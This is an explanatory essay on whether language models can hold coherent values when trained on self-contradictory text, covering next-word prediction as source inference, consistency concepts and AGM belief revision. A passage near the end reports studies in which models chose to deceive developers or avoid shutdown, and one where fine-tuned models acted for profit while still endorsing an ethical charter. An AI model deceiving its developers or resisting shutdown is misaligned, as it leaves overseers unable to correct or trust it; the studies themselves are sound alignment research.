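# Can a language model hold coherent values when its training text contradicts itself?

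## What it means for a text, or a model, to have contradictory values

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next piece. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of writing, its corpus, whose writers disagree with one another. The same corpus can hold arguments for and against the death penalty, religious and secular accounts of duty, and advice both to tell hard truths and to spare people's feelings. Chatbots that run on such models nevertheless give moral advice and make choices on people's behalf, and researchers speak of their "values". Computer scientists and philosophers use tools from probability theory, logic and the philosophy of mind to study whether such a system can have one coherent set of values, or only incompatible ones that appear on different occasions.

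### From predicting text to giving advice

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, as *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes it, the model receives the beginning of a document (a book, a news article, some code, a forum thread) and learns to predict what comes next. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, whether a speech or a quarrel. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on dialogues between a user and a character labelled "Assistant", adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that helpful and accurate replies become more probable and harmful or inaccurate ones less so. Pretraining supplies the vast majority of the data, as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) points out, but developers usually introduce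 the assistant's values only afterwards.

Neither stage leaves a list of values in the model that a researcher could read, so researchers start from its behaviour when they attribute values to it. A value here is a lasting tendency to rank, choose or recommend some things over others, and using the word does not imply that the model has experiences. This usage is based on interpretationism, a view in the philosophy of mind that Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply to language models. Interpretationism holds that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them explains its behaviour well.

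One can use the test without accepting the whole doctrine. Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran it as an experiment in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains, one of which was screening patients for chronic kidney disease, and asked about each case in 16 ways, such as requesting a probability, a decision or a bet at stated odds. Then they tested whether a single hidden number per case, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict the answers to some prompts from the answers to others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. For weaker models, they were much less accurate. The experiment covers beliefs about facts, and values need their own evidence, but it suggests that good evidence would be very few hidden quantities that predict a great many answers.

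Marks and colleagues think it is problematic to attribute values to the network but sensible to attribute them to a character in the text it generates, much as readers discuss the values of someone in a novel. A novelist can write a bigot and a saint into the same book without being either, so evidence that a model can produce characters with conflicting values doesn't show that any one character's values contradict each other.

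### How a corpus can conflict with itself

Some conflicts concern facts. Wikipedia, a standard part of training corpora, contains conflicts of this kind. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) sampled 700 individual facts from the English edition, searched the rest of the encyclopedia for statements that contradicted them, and checked the hits by hand. They confirmed 23 contradictions and estimated the rate at 3.3 per cent, give or take 1.7 points. This is a lower bound because the search can miss contradictions. In one example, François de Bourbon-Montpensier receives the title of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere wrongly dates the title's creation 23 years earlier, an error that can be confirmed in a good enough archive.

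A training corpus can contain both sides of a disagreement about values without settling it. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified about 474,000 documents from Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus of the open model OLMo 3. They found that 3.84 per cent leaned left and 2.17 per cent leaned right, with the rest neutral or unpolitical. These shares are small, but the corpus is four terabytes, so it still contains a considerable amount of political argument. In the corpora they examined, left- and right-leaning documents differed in their most common subjects, but there was a large overlap, for instance on climate protection and relations with China.

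One person's values can also conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* retells Sartre's story of a student whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student believed he ought to go and fight, and also that he ought to stay with his mother, who had no other consolation. He could not do both, but his beliefs were not strictly contradictory. To contradict "I ought to go", he would have to accept "it is not the case that I ought to go", and he never does. The philosopher Ruth Marcus proposed calling a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. The student's two rules are consistent by this definition, because they would never conflict in a world without war.

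A dilemma produces a contradiction only when combined with further principles. Suppose first that whatever an obligatory act unavoidably brings about is also obligatory. The student ought to stay, and staying unavoidably brings about not going, so he ought not to go. Suppose also that no act is both obligatory and forbidden. Since he ought to go, it is not the case that he ought not to go, which contradicts the earlier conclusion. Philosophers who believe in genuine dilemmas often reject the first principle. A corpus full of dilemmas is therefore compatible with consistent values, though its rules may not pick out one action in the hard cases.

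A smaller example does contain an outright contradiction. Let L be the sentence that telling a dying patient a comforting falsehood is lying, and let W be the sentence that it is wrong. Now take three sentences:

- if L then W
- L
- not W

Any two of these sentences are consistent, but all three together are not, because "if L then W" and L entail W. A strict moralist accepts "if L then W" and L, and concludes that the comforting falsehood is wrong. Someone gentler accepts "if L then W" and "not W", and concludes that the falsehood is not really a lie. A defender of white lies accepts L and "not W", and so rejects the conditional. If each of them writes an essay and someone collects the essays in one volume, the volume contains all three sentences, even though no contributor has contradicted himself.

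### Consistent, coherent, stable

Researchers use "consistency" for several different properties. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed the research in *Consistency in Language Models* and found that the term has no agreed definition and that some definitions contradict each other. Some studies test for logical contradictions, some test whether a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded, and others test whether it keeps to the same moral values across situations.

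Statements are consistent if they can all be true together, and choices are consistent if one ranking fits them all. Values are coherent if they are consistent and if what a model favours in one case predicts what it favours in related cases. They are stable if they do not change with wording, context or time.

Suppose a chatbot advises a doctor with a dying patient, a vet with a child whose dog is dying, and a teacher with a hopeless pupil, and recommends either the truth or a kind falsehood to each. If its output every day, in any wording, is that lying is always wrong and that the doctor should lie, its answers are stable but inconsistent, and therefore also incoherent, since coherence requires consistency by definition. Suppose instead that it recommends truth to the doctor, falsehood to the vet and truth to the teacher, for no reason that anyone can find in the cases, and that tomorrow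 the pattern is different. Today's answers are consistent, since all of them could be right, but they are not coherent, because the advice to the doctor doesn't help predict the advice to the vet, and they are not stable, because they change the next day. If it recommends truth in all three cases on Monday and kind falsehoods in all three on Tuesday, its answers are coherent within each day but unstable across them.

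*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) argues that trust depends on coherence. If an agent's choice in one situation gives no idea of its choice in a similar one, nobody can rely on the agent, however reasonable each choice looks alone. The paper adds that it is easy to find a ranking that fits a fixed list of choices, so a better test is whether the ranking extends to new cases. For example, a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. If it prefers B to the improved version, its preferences run in a circle.

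But a change of answer counts against coherence only when nothing in the situation explains it. Minder and colleagues use the word "persona" for the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and note that a persona doesn't have to behave the same way everywhere. For example, people write formally at work and casually to friends.

### The sceptical argument

With these terms a sceptic can argue as follows.

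1. The corpus asserts incompatible values.
2. Pretraining rewards a model for reproducing all of them and never for reconciling them.
3. So the model holds incompatible values, each of which surfaces in its own context.
4. Whatever holds values in that way has no coherent values.
5. Post-training does not change this.

Therefore a language model cannot hold coherent values.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, comes close to the part of this argument that concerns pretraining. He imagines an encyclopedia written by three equally large groups of authors. One group believes a set of propositions A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. A model trained on this encyclopedia will produce articles that contradict one another, and Andreas concludes that the model as a whole is clearly not an agent with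 something to communicate. He adds in a footnote that when a corpus's authors have incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to encode a belief about any proposition. The beliefs belong to the individual authors it imitates. This differs from premise 3, because a model with no beliefs of its own has no conflicting beliefs. The paper is optimistic on balance, because Andreas thinks such a model can imitate a single coherent author when the context calls for it.

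Premise 2 is that pretraining never rewards reconciliation. *VAL-Bench* (2025) describes a possible alternative, a training method that would revise beliefs as conflicting text came in and use the amount of disagreement to set how firmly each one is held. "Vaccines are good for society" would then end up better entrenched than "technology is an inherent good". But nobody has a way to measure contradiction between representations inside a neural network. So premise 2 is right that no step in pretraining aims at reconciliation. Whether accurate prediction brings some order to the conflicting sources anyway is a separate mathematical question.

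Premise 5 has some support from Minder and colleagues, who describe the usual assistant as an interpolation of whatever voices the corpus contained, "lightly anchored by post-training". But they regard this as a defect of the usual order of training, and they tried to repair it by inserting short first-person reflections, based on a written set of principles, into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. The resulting models ranked truthfulness and justice above other values, while the comparison models put learning and creativity first. If that is possible, the "cannot" in the conclusion is too strong, and the argument applies at most to models trained in the ordinary way. Even for those, the evidence is mixed. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's political stances pointed in the same direction before and after post-training, which fits the premise. But post-training mostly preserved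 a lean to one side, which is hardly a contradiction.

### Whether a corpus asserts anything

One objection to Premise 1 is that a library can own both Kant's condemnation of lying and books defending it, yet the library asserts nothing about lying. Lederman and Mahowald offer a possible explanation. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, and the same word on an accidental photocopy of the page refers to him only because the biographer's did. The copy's meaning is derivative, and only something with beliefs, desires and intentions produces meaning that isn't. If the same is true of claims, those in a corpus belong to its authors, and no additional author makes them all. The volume of essays on the dying patient then contains a contradiction only for a reader who treats it as one speaker.

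The sceptic can adopt a weaker premise, that the corpus contains text by people who assert incompatible values. This change doesn't affect premise 2, because prediction rewards reproducing text whoever endorses it. Premise 3 is harder to defend, because it moves from reproducing values to holding them, and a library reproduces values without holding them.

A model may be more than a library. Lederman and Mahowald think there is some evidence for this, because models can invent a name for a newly invented thing, and such a name cannot borrow its reference from the training text. If a model is like a library, it has no values, so the sceptic is right that it lacks coherent ones, but not because the corpus contradicts itself. If it is like a librarian, it can have read both sides on lying without agreeing with both. Either way, we cannot infer contradictory values from a contradictory corpus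 without some account of what training does to the text.

The sceptic's better reply is that single authors contradict themselves too, so sorting a corpus by author would leave those contradictions in place. Andreas included such authors, who believe everything, in his toy encyclopedia. When he trained a small network on 10,000 such documents, 36 per cent of the documents the network generated fitted only those authors, so it had reproduced inconsistency within a single voice. Some texts with many authors are also meant to be read as one account. Semnani and colleagues treat two dates for one title as an error that needs correcting, which would make little sense if the text were a collection of separate books.

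This defends much of premise 1 but weakens premise 4. People who contradict themselves about lying still have values, often coherent enough for their friends to predict what they will do. If contradictory statements proved that someone's values were incoherent, hardly anybody would have coherent ones. Smolin and Wilder make a similar point about belief, arguing that humans show all the failures that critics hold against models, such as giving different answers to different framings. The sceptic therefore has to show something about how a model's conflicting answers relate to one another, not only that they exist.

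### What an experiment could find

A model that gives contradictory answers may have one value system that it expresses noisily. It may instead have several fragments, which are internally consistent sets of values that are each active only in some situations. Or it may have no structure at all, so that no answer helps to predict another. Suppose a model recommends telling the dying patient the truth in seven answers out of ten. With one noisy system, the three exceptions fall at random. With fragments, they might come whenever the prompt reads like a hospice leaflet, along with a whole set of other gentle answers. With no structure, the seven-in-ten rate is an accident of this question and doesn't help to predict the model's answer to the next.

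Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, argue for something like the noisy system. They define a model's values as the latent, stable preference structure behind its subjective judgments. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey, using ten dimensions of value from social psychology. Each model's answers varied from one query to the next around a steady centre, and for 11 of 21 representative models the spread was smaller than in any national group of humans. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's answers range over everything its corpus contains. It does not rule out fragments, because a model that switches between two fragments in fixed proportions also has a steady centre.

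An average score can hide contradictory views. Ceron and colleagues collected 2,160 answers to each of 239 policy statements, using many different wordings, and scored each model's stance from −1 to 1. Most of the models had a very weak stance on law and order. A score near zero could mean that a model answers at random, or that it has two firm, opposite views that different wordings bring out.

To tell these apart, we have to check whether the deviations are correlated. Smolin and Wilder did a version of this for belief. After fitting one hidden number per case, they allowed the hidden state two dimensions and found no detectable improvement in predictions. One number was enough for kidney disease, a party game of hidden roles, and the results of survey experiments. It may not be enough for whether to lie to the dying, where the people who wrote the corpus disagree even when they have all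 the facts.

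## What next-word training does with contradictory text

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters to lower one number, the loss. At each point in the corpus, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the word that came next. (Models predict tokens, which can be parts of words, but the difference doesn't matter here.) With logarithms to base 2, the loss is one bit when that probability is one half, two bits when it is a quarter, and very large when it is near zero.

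Suppose the words "Telling a dying patient a comforting falsehood is" occur many times in a corpus, followed by "wrong" in a fraction p of the cases and by "kind" in the rest. If the model gives "wrong" a probability of q, its average loss on the next word is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is lowest when q = p. The best prediction therefore matches the frequency in the corpus, and a model that became certain of either answer would incur a large loss whenever the other came next.

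### Why the best predictor infers who is speaking

The surrounding text usually gives some clue to who wrote the sentence. Let source A be a group of strict moralists who supply 70 per cent of the text on this subject and write "wrong" 90 per cent of the time. Source B, a gentler group, supplies the other 30 per cent and writes "wrong" 10 per cent of the time. If nothing in the context favours either source, the frequency of "wrong" is

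0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

This is a case of the law of total probability. For any number of sources,

P(next | context) = Σ P(source | context) × P(next | source, context),

where the sum runs over the sources. Bayes' rule supplies the first factor: P(source | context) is proportional to P(source) × P(context | source), the source's share of the text multiplied by how often it produces such a context.

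Now suppose the passage opens in the style of a hospice leaflet, and that this opening is eight times as likely under B as under A. The weights become 0.7 for A and 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 for B. Dividing each by their total of 3.1 gives A a probability of about 0.23 and B about 0.77. The probability of "wrong" is now 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.1, or about 0.28. The sources still disagree, and the model's parameters are the same. The contradiction in the corpus has become dependence on context in the model. The two probabilities are consistent because 0.66 applies before the opening is known and 0.28 applies after.

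The loss shows how strongly training favours this. The best possible average loss on the word is 0.92 bits when the context gives no cue to the source, and 0.47 bits when it reveals the source. A model that followed the moralists' text and gave "wrong" a probability of 0.9 everywhere would have an average loss of 1.23 bits. Pretraining therefore penalises reconciliation in this example, so premise 2 of the sceptical argument, that pretraining never rewards it, is if anything too weak here.

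But the same arithmetic counts against premise 3, that the model holds incompatible values. Suppose the passage goes on to a second question that divides A and B in the same proportions, and that each source answers its questions independently. Once the first verdict is "wrong", the probability that the source is A rises from 0.70 to 0.95, and the probability of a second "wrong" rises from 0.66 to 0.86. Across many such passages, the model's two verdicts will differ in 18 per cent, compared with 45 per cent if it drew each verdict separately at 0.66. A's own verdicts also differ 18 per cent of the time, as do B's (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so the disagreement between the sources adds no inconsistency within a passage. The remaining inconsistency comes from authors who contradict themselves, and prediction does not remove it.

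The sceptic could reply that a model that writes like A in one passage and like B in another fits premise 3. It does if producing a verdict is enough for holding a value. Going by the mathematics alone, though, A and B hold the values, and the model estimates which of them is writing. In the terms used earlier, the model behaves as if it had fragments, each roughly as coherent as the people it came from.

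The formula also reveals little about how a network works internally. It is a mathematical identity that holds for any way of dividing a corpus into sources, so any perfect predictor must agree with it, whatever method the predictor uses. Experiments are needed to determine whether actual networks infer something like who is speaking.

### Evidence that networks infer the source

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula, with an integral instead of a sum, to explain why a model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. In the paper's setting, every document has a hidden concept, such as the usual layout of a short biography, that governs how one word leads to the next. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", a good predictor infers the concept and continues "Marie Curie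 was" with "Polish".

The paper proves that the weight of each wrong concept shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt, leaving the right concept dominant. The proof assumes that the model fits its corpus perfectly and that the concepts differ enough to outweigh the oddity of a prompt made of disconnected examples. The two moral sources behave similarly. After three independent cues as strong as the hospice opening, the probability of A is below 0.5%.

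The assumption of a perfect fit was the weak point, and later work has measured how close real networks come. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on artificial sequences and compared them with a Bayesian predictor that knew the possible types of source but not which one had produced each sequence. No other predictor has as low an expected training loss. In the test closest to a mixed corpus, each sequence came from one of three families of sources, without a label. After four symbols, the loss of four-layer networks exceeded that of the Bayesian predictor by about 0.005 bits in one run and 0.003 in another. Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, tested networks on identifying which of two hypotheses had generated the data in the prompt. The networks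 approximated the likelihood-ratio test, the optimal method, which weighs evidence in the same way as the factor-of-eight calculation above.

Feder and Urbanke also tested their networks on sequences from sources outside the training families. The networks treated these sequences as if they came from a familiar family, and their loss stayed at about 2.31 bits per symbol, close to the 2.24 that theory predicted for a Bayesian that considers only the training families. A model that learned only from A and B would presumably treat a third moral outlook as a blend of the two.

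Large models trained on ordinary text fit the theory less well. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tests for the martingale property, which requires a predictor's average forecast to stay the same as it extends the text with its own output. In the example, a first verdict of "wrong" raises the next forecast to 0.86 and a first verdict of "kind" lowers it to 0.26, but their average, weighted by how often each verdict occurs, is still 0.66. The paper reports violations of this property in language models, so the mixture formula describes such models only approximately.

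### What makes a group of sources hang together

A corpus has millions of authors, and few write about everything. To predict what an author would write on a new subject, a model has to group authors by what they have in common. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that models learn a "truthful persona" by grouping writers who tend to be right and share features such as a formal style. After they fine-tuned a small chatbot on true answers to some questions, it answered unrelated questions truthfully 74 per cent of the time, up from 39 per cent.

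To test whether the corpus was responsible, Joshi and colleagues built a corpus of arithmetic equations. Every operator had a true and a false meaning (addition and subtraction, for example), and each equation carried the name of the agent who had written it. In one version, some agents used the true meanings nearly always and others nearly never. In the other, each agent was right about some operators and wrong about the rest, with little overlap. The researchers then introduced new agents, whose equations the network saw for only three of four operators. In the first version, the network gave true answers on the fourth operator for newcomers who had been truthful on the other three. In the second, there was no clear pattern. The network even gave false answers for the most truthful newcomer, because the training agent that newcomer most resembled had been wrong about the fourth operator.

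Coherence requires that what a model values in one case predicts what it values in related cases. A model can learn such connections from next-word training only if they exist in the views of the people who wrote its training text. If people who condemn white lies also tend to condemn flattery, a model that has condemned white lies in a passage will probably go on to condemn flattery. Training does not teach the model to connect the two if opinions on them are unrelated across the corpus, even when there are good philosophical reasons to connect them.

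Joshi and colleagues also examined the network's internal activity just before it answered. They could read off the true answer in 92 to 100 per cent of cases and the false one in 79 to 96 per cent, depending on the agent, compared with 24 to 48 per cent for the answer to an unrelated operation. So the network seems to have computed both answers and then selected one to suit the agent. But the network had only four layers, and each equation was labelled with its author, which ordinary text often is not.

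### Does training favour the correct side?

The true and false answers in that experiment were equally hard to compute. In real disagreements one side may be easier to learn, and a network with limited capacity might drift towards it, which would be an undesigned kind of reconciliation. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, looked for this drift by training networks from scratch on mathematics that contradicts itself. His main corpora contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. The errors were random in one version, while in another a single false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c, produced all the errors of a given type.

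The usual way to score such a model is to compare the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution and count how often the correct one wins. Krestnikov shows that this comparison is unfair when the error can take many forms. Suppose there are ten possible errors. A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its corpus gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.05. It wins every comparison without favouring the truth at all. He therefore added up the probabilities of all the errors that his generator could produce:

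share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false)).

A model that only matches frequencies scores 50 per cent on this measure, no matter how many forms the error can take. The table gives the results in per cent. Pair accuracy is the older measure.

| Parameters | Pair accuracy, random errors | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 18.6 | 43.5 |
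| 12 million | 84.1 | 31.6 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 44.1 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 59.0 | 48.8 |

The network with 86 million parameters does prefer the correct solution to random errors, but its preference is only 9 points above chance, compared with the 37 points one would infer from pair accuracy. A network of the same size scored 59.4 per cent on a second corpus made with a different generator. The smaller networks' very low shares are partly an artefact, because small networks assign probability to wrong solutions that never occurred in training. Even on a related corpus with no false solutions, the smallest network scored 64 per cent, where a perfect one would score 100.

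No size of network favoured the truth over a coherent false rule. The true solution ranked higher in slightly under 50 per cent of pairs because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the share was between 46.7 and 49.3 per cent. Frequency mattered much more. When 60 per cent of the solutions in a corpus followed the false rule, the smallest network ranked the false solution higher in 72 per cent of pairs, and when 80 per cent did, it ranked the false solution higher in 90 per cent. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because one rule yields one error per problem. Networks did not favour the truth in ordinary prose either. Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs by a fixed scheme, so that France always became Japan and Paris became Tokyo, and networks trained on an equal mix of the two versions did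 not favour the originals.

Krestnikov expected networks to prefer whichever system takes less information to describe, and two of his experiments at first seemed to confirm this. In one, a false rule was picked at random from a set for each problem. Going from one rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47 to 79 per cent, but the correct share stayed at 48 per cent, and with ten rules it fell to 39. In the other, a single false rule drew on a stored table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share against the one error in the corpus rose from 56 to 72 per cent as the table grew, but its share against every error the table could have produced fell from 56 to 51. In both experiments the network couldn't predict the specific error, so it spread its probability over many, and the old measures counted this as a preference for the correct solution. Krestnikov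 withdrew both experiments as evidence for his explanation and kept them as warnings about the measures.

A further experiment points to the predictability of the errors instead. Krestnikov scored all versions against the same set of possible errors, about 17 per problem, and varied how errors were selected from that set for the corpus. When the selection was random, the correct share was 54.9 per cent in a network of 474 million parameters. It fell to 43.4 per cent when the last digit of a number in the problem determined the error, a pattern the network could learn. Patterns that depended on two or three digits were harder to learn and gave about 49 per cent, and one that no network learned gave 54.8 per cent. Networks of up to 3.08 billion parameters showed the same contrast between random and learnable errors.

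The correct solution still had 65 per cent of the probability against the particular error that the corpus contained, so the results don't show that the networks came to favour the learnable falsehood. The lower share could also mean that the network had become less confident of the correct solution, and Krestnikov's saved results can't separate the two explanations. One exception to his finding about coherent rules is a rule that added a fixed constant to the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution alone. It lost to the correct solution at every size, and he has no tested explanation for this.

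### Two incompatible facts in one network

In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) studied what happens inside a network that has learned a contradiction. They invented 1,000 people with two biographies each, identical except for one detail such as the university attended, and another 1,000 with a single biography each. They continued pretraining four models on these texts, and trained a comparison copy of each model without the contradictory versions.

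They then read each model's provisional answer at each layer to prompts such as "Niels Cavalli studies at University of". In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both copies grew steadily more certain until about layer 40. After that, the comparison copy kept growing more certain, while the copy with two biographies became less certain. The other models showed the same late divergence.

Pham and colleagues could also change the answer. They identified the attention heads (components that carry information from one position in the text to another) that contributed most to one of the two universities, and amplified them fivefold. This switched the answer to that university in 84 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model. For contradictions about real people and events, the rate was 48 to 78 per cent. They also looked for a common set of heads that resolves contradictions in general, but found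 no good candidate. They tentatively conclude that separate circuits retrieve the two facts, and that the prompt determines which has the stronger signal.

If so, the network stores the contradiction without any procedure for resolving it, which supports premise 3's claim about storage. But a person can remember two incompatible reports of where someone studied without believing both, and the experiment doesn't show whether the models hold two beliefs or only store two reports. The contradictions also came late, after the models had already done most of their learning.

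### From sums to values

Moral disagreements resemble Krestnikov's coherent rules more than his random errors. Someone who thinks lying is always wrong and someone who thinks kindness comes first can both apply their principle to case after case, and a model can learn to predict either. There may also be no correct answer for training to favour. Even where there is one, training seems to have favoured the truth over random errors because the errors were unpredictable, and a well-developed moral error is predictable. If the analogy holds, pretraining would give less weight to arbitrary opinions, which nothing else in a text helps to predict, and would retain the organised moral traditions together, each roughly in proportion to how much its adherents wrote.

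Some evidence suggests that base models represent several moral outlooks at once. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined seven base models for the five "foundations" of a psychological theory of morality, which include care, loyalty and respect for authority. In all seven, each foundation corresponded to its own direction in the model's internal activity. But a model needs to recognise the language of loyalty in order to predict it, so this is evidence of what the model can distinguish and only weak evidence of what it favours.

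Models' political stances do seem to reflect the proportions of views in their training text. Ceron and colleagues scored several training corpora on eight policy issues by the balance of documents for and against, and compared the scores with the stances of models trained on them. The average correlation was 0.88. For OLMo 3 it was 0.92 before post-training, though for Pythia, an older model, it was weaker and not statistically significant. Most of the models had hardly any stance on law and order, the issue on which supporters and opponents were most evenly balanced in the pretraining corpora. A model that matches frequencies would behave this way. However, eight issues are a small sample, and Ceron and colleagues stress that a correlation can't show that changing the corpus would change the model.

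In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI systems. They then told each model it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions, one of which was "misaligned", such as deceiving its developers or avoiding being shut down. A model trained on the ordinary corpus chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. Removing most text about AI lowered this to 31 per cent. Adding synthetic documents in which AI systems behave badly, about 1 per cent of the training text, raised it to 51 per cent, and adding a similar quantity in which they behave well lowered it to 9 per cent. On questions with no matching synthetic documents, the examples of good behaviour still cut the rate from 40 to 6 per cent, while the examples of bad behaviour had no effect.

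The mixture formula helps to explain why 1 per cent of a corpus can have such a large effect. A source's influence depends on its share of the text that fits the present context, and the added documents were about AI systems facing these same choices. In the same way, a few pages on comforting the dying could dominate a model's advice to a doctor, even in a corpus mostly about football. But the formula doesn't obviously explain why good examples moved the models six times as far as bad ones. The quantities were nearly equal, so something besides the number of documents must also matter. None of these models was trained on both sets of synthetic documents, which would have directly tested the effect of a contradictory corpus.

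Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, came closer to that test. They continued the pretraining of existing models on documents about dispatchers who choose ships for trading voyages. For some models the dispatchers followed an ethical charter, and for others they maximised profit. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples of the task in which both motives led to the same ship. Because the examples fitted either motive, the documents determined which one the models followed when the two later diverged. Models trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and those trained on the profit documents chose profit 92 per cent of the time.

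The effect was easy to undo. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive, the charter model followed its charter only 13 per cent of the time and the profit model chose profit 46 per cent of the time. When a tenth of the examples favoured the charter and a tenth favoured profit, both motives weakened. Yet in ordinary conversation, the charter model that now mostly chose profit endorsed the charter about as often as the one that still followed it. One explanation is that the 164 examples changed which dispatcher the model imitates when given a list of ships, but left it able to use what it had learned about the charter in other situations.

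## How belief revision and merging would resolve the contradictions

Next-word training stores conflicting views together, and which one the model expresses depends on the context. Logicians have studied an alternative, in which a reasoner who meets a contradiction gives up some beliefs to remove it. The dominant theory of how an ideal reasoner should change its mind dates from 1985 and is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Few people reason that way, but the theory gives an exact standard to compare training with.

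### What the AGM theory requires

Belief revision theory represents a reasoner's beliefs by a belief set K, a set of sentences that contains everything that follows from it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Logic of Belief Revision*, 2006). In symbols, K = Cn(K), where Cn(A) is the set of all logical consequences of A. Nobody believes every consequence of what they believe, so the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted a belief set as what someone is committed to believing.

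Three operations change a belief set. Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p, removes nothing and draws the consequences, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, together with enough other sentences that p no longer follows. Revision, K \* p, adds p and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent. The Levi identity defines revision through the other two operations:

K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

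The reasoner first gives up the negation of p and then adds p. Six basic postulates state what any rational revision must satisfy.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K \* p = Cn(K \* p) | The result contains all its own consequences. |
| Success | p ∈ K \* p | The reasoner accepts the new sentence. |
| Inclusion | K \* p ⊆ K + p | Revision adds nothing that expansion would not add. |
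| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K \* p = K + p | If the new sentence conflicts with nothing, the reasoner gives up nothing. |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K \* p | A consistent input gives a consistent result. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K \* p = K \* q | The wording of the input makes no difference. |

These postulates don't fully determine which beliefs to give up. A reasoner who learned that one date in an encyclopedia was wrong could forget the whole encyclopedia, keeping only the correction and its consequences, and still satisfy all six. Gärdenfors therefore added a ranking of beliefs by "epistemic entrenchment", which reflects how useful each belief is in inquiry or deliberation. When a reasoner must give up beliefs, the least entrenched go first. A law of nature is usually more entrenched than a single observation, because it explains more. The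 ranking has to respect logic, so if p implies q, then q is at least as entrenched as p, and a conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its least entrenched part.

### Two ways out of one contradiction

Let L again be the sentence that telling a dying patient a comforting falsehood is lying, and W the sentence that it is wrong. A strict moralist believes L and "if L then W", so her belief set also contains W. Suppose she becomes convinced of "not W" after years of hospital work. By the Levi identity, she must first contract her belief set by W and then add "not W".

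To contract by W, she looks for the largest parts of her belief set that do not imply W. If L and W are the only basic sentences, there are two such parts. The first contains L but not the conditional, and adding "not W" to it gives the view of someone who defends white lies, that the falsehood is a lie but is not wrong. The second contains the conditional but not L, and adding "not W" to it gives the view that the falsehood is not wrong and therefore not a lie. AGM also allows her to keep only what the two parts have in common, in which case she believes "not W" and has no opinion on L.

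Logic alone does not determine which of these outcomes follows; that depends on how entrenched her beliefs are. By Gärdenfors's rule, a belief q survives contraction by p if "p or q" is more entrenched than p. L therefore survives if "L or W" is more entrenched than W. The conditional survives if it is itself more entrenched than W, because "W, or if L then W" is equivalent to "if L then W". Together, "L or W" and the conditional are equivalent to W, so W is exactly as entrenched as the weaker of them. She therefore keeps L and gives up the conditional if "L or W" is the more entrenched of the two, keeps the conditional and gives up L if the conditional is, and loses both if they are tied. Roughly, a moralist will reclassify the falsehood if she builds her ethics on the rule against lying, but will make an exception to the rule if she is surer of what counts as a lie.

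The hard part is then obtaining the ranking. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that the theory offers little guidance on how to derive one from people, data or expert knowledge. The survey adds that exact revision is computationally intractable in the worst case, so large systems have to approximate it and may lose the theory's guarantees.

### Belief bases and the dispute over recovery

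A belief set is a poor model of a contradictory corpus. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so the only inconsistent belief set is the one that contains every sentence in the language. A contradictory encyclopedia and a contradictory cookbook would therefore have the same belief set, and no contraction could recover the difference between them.

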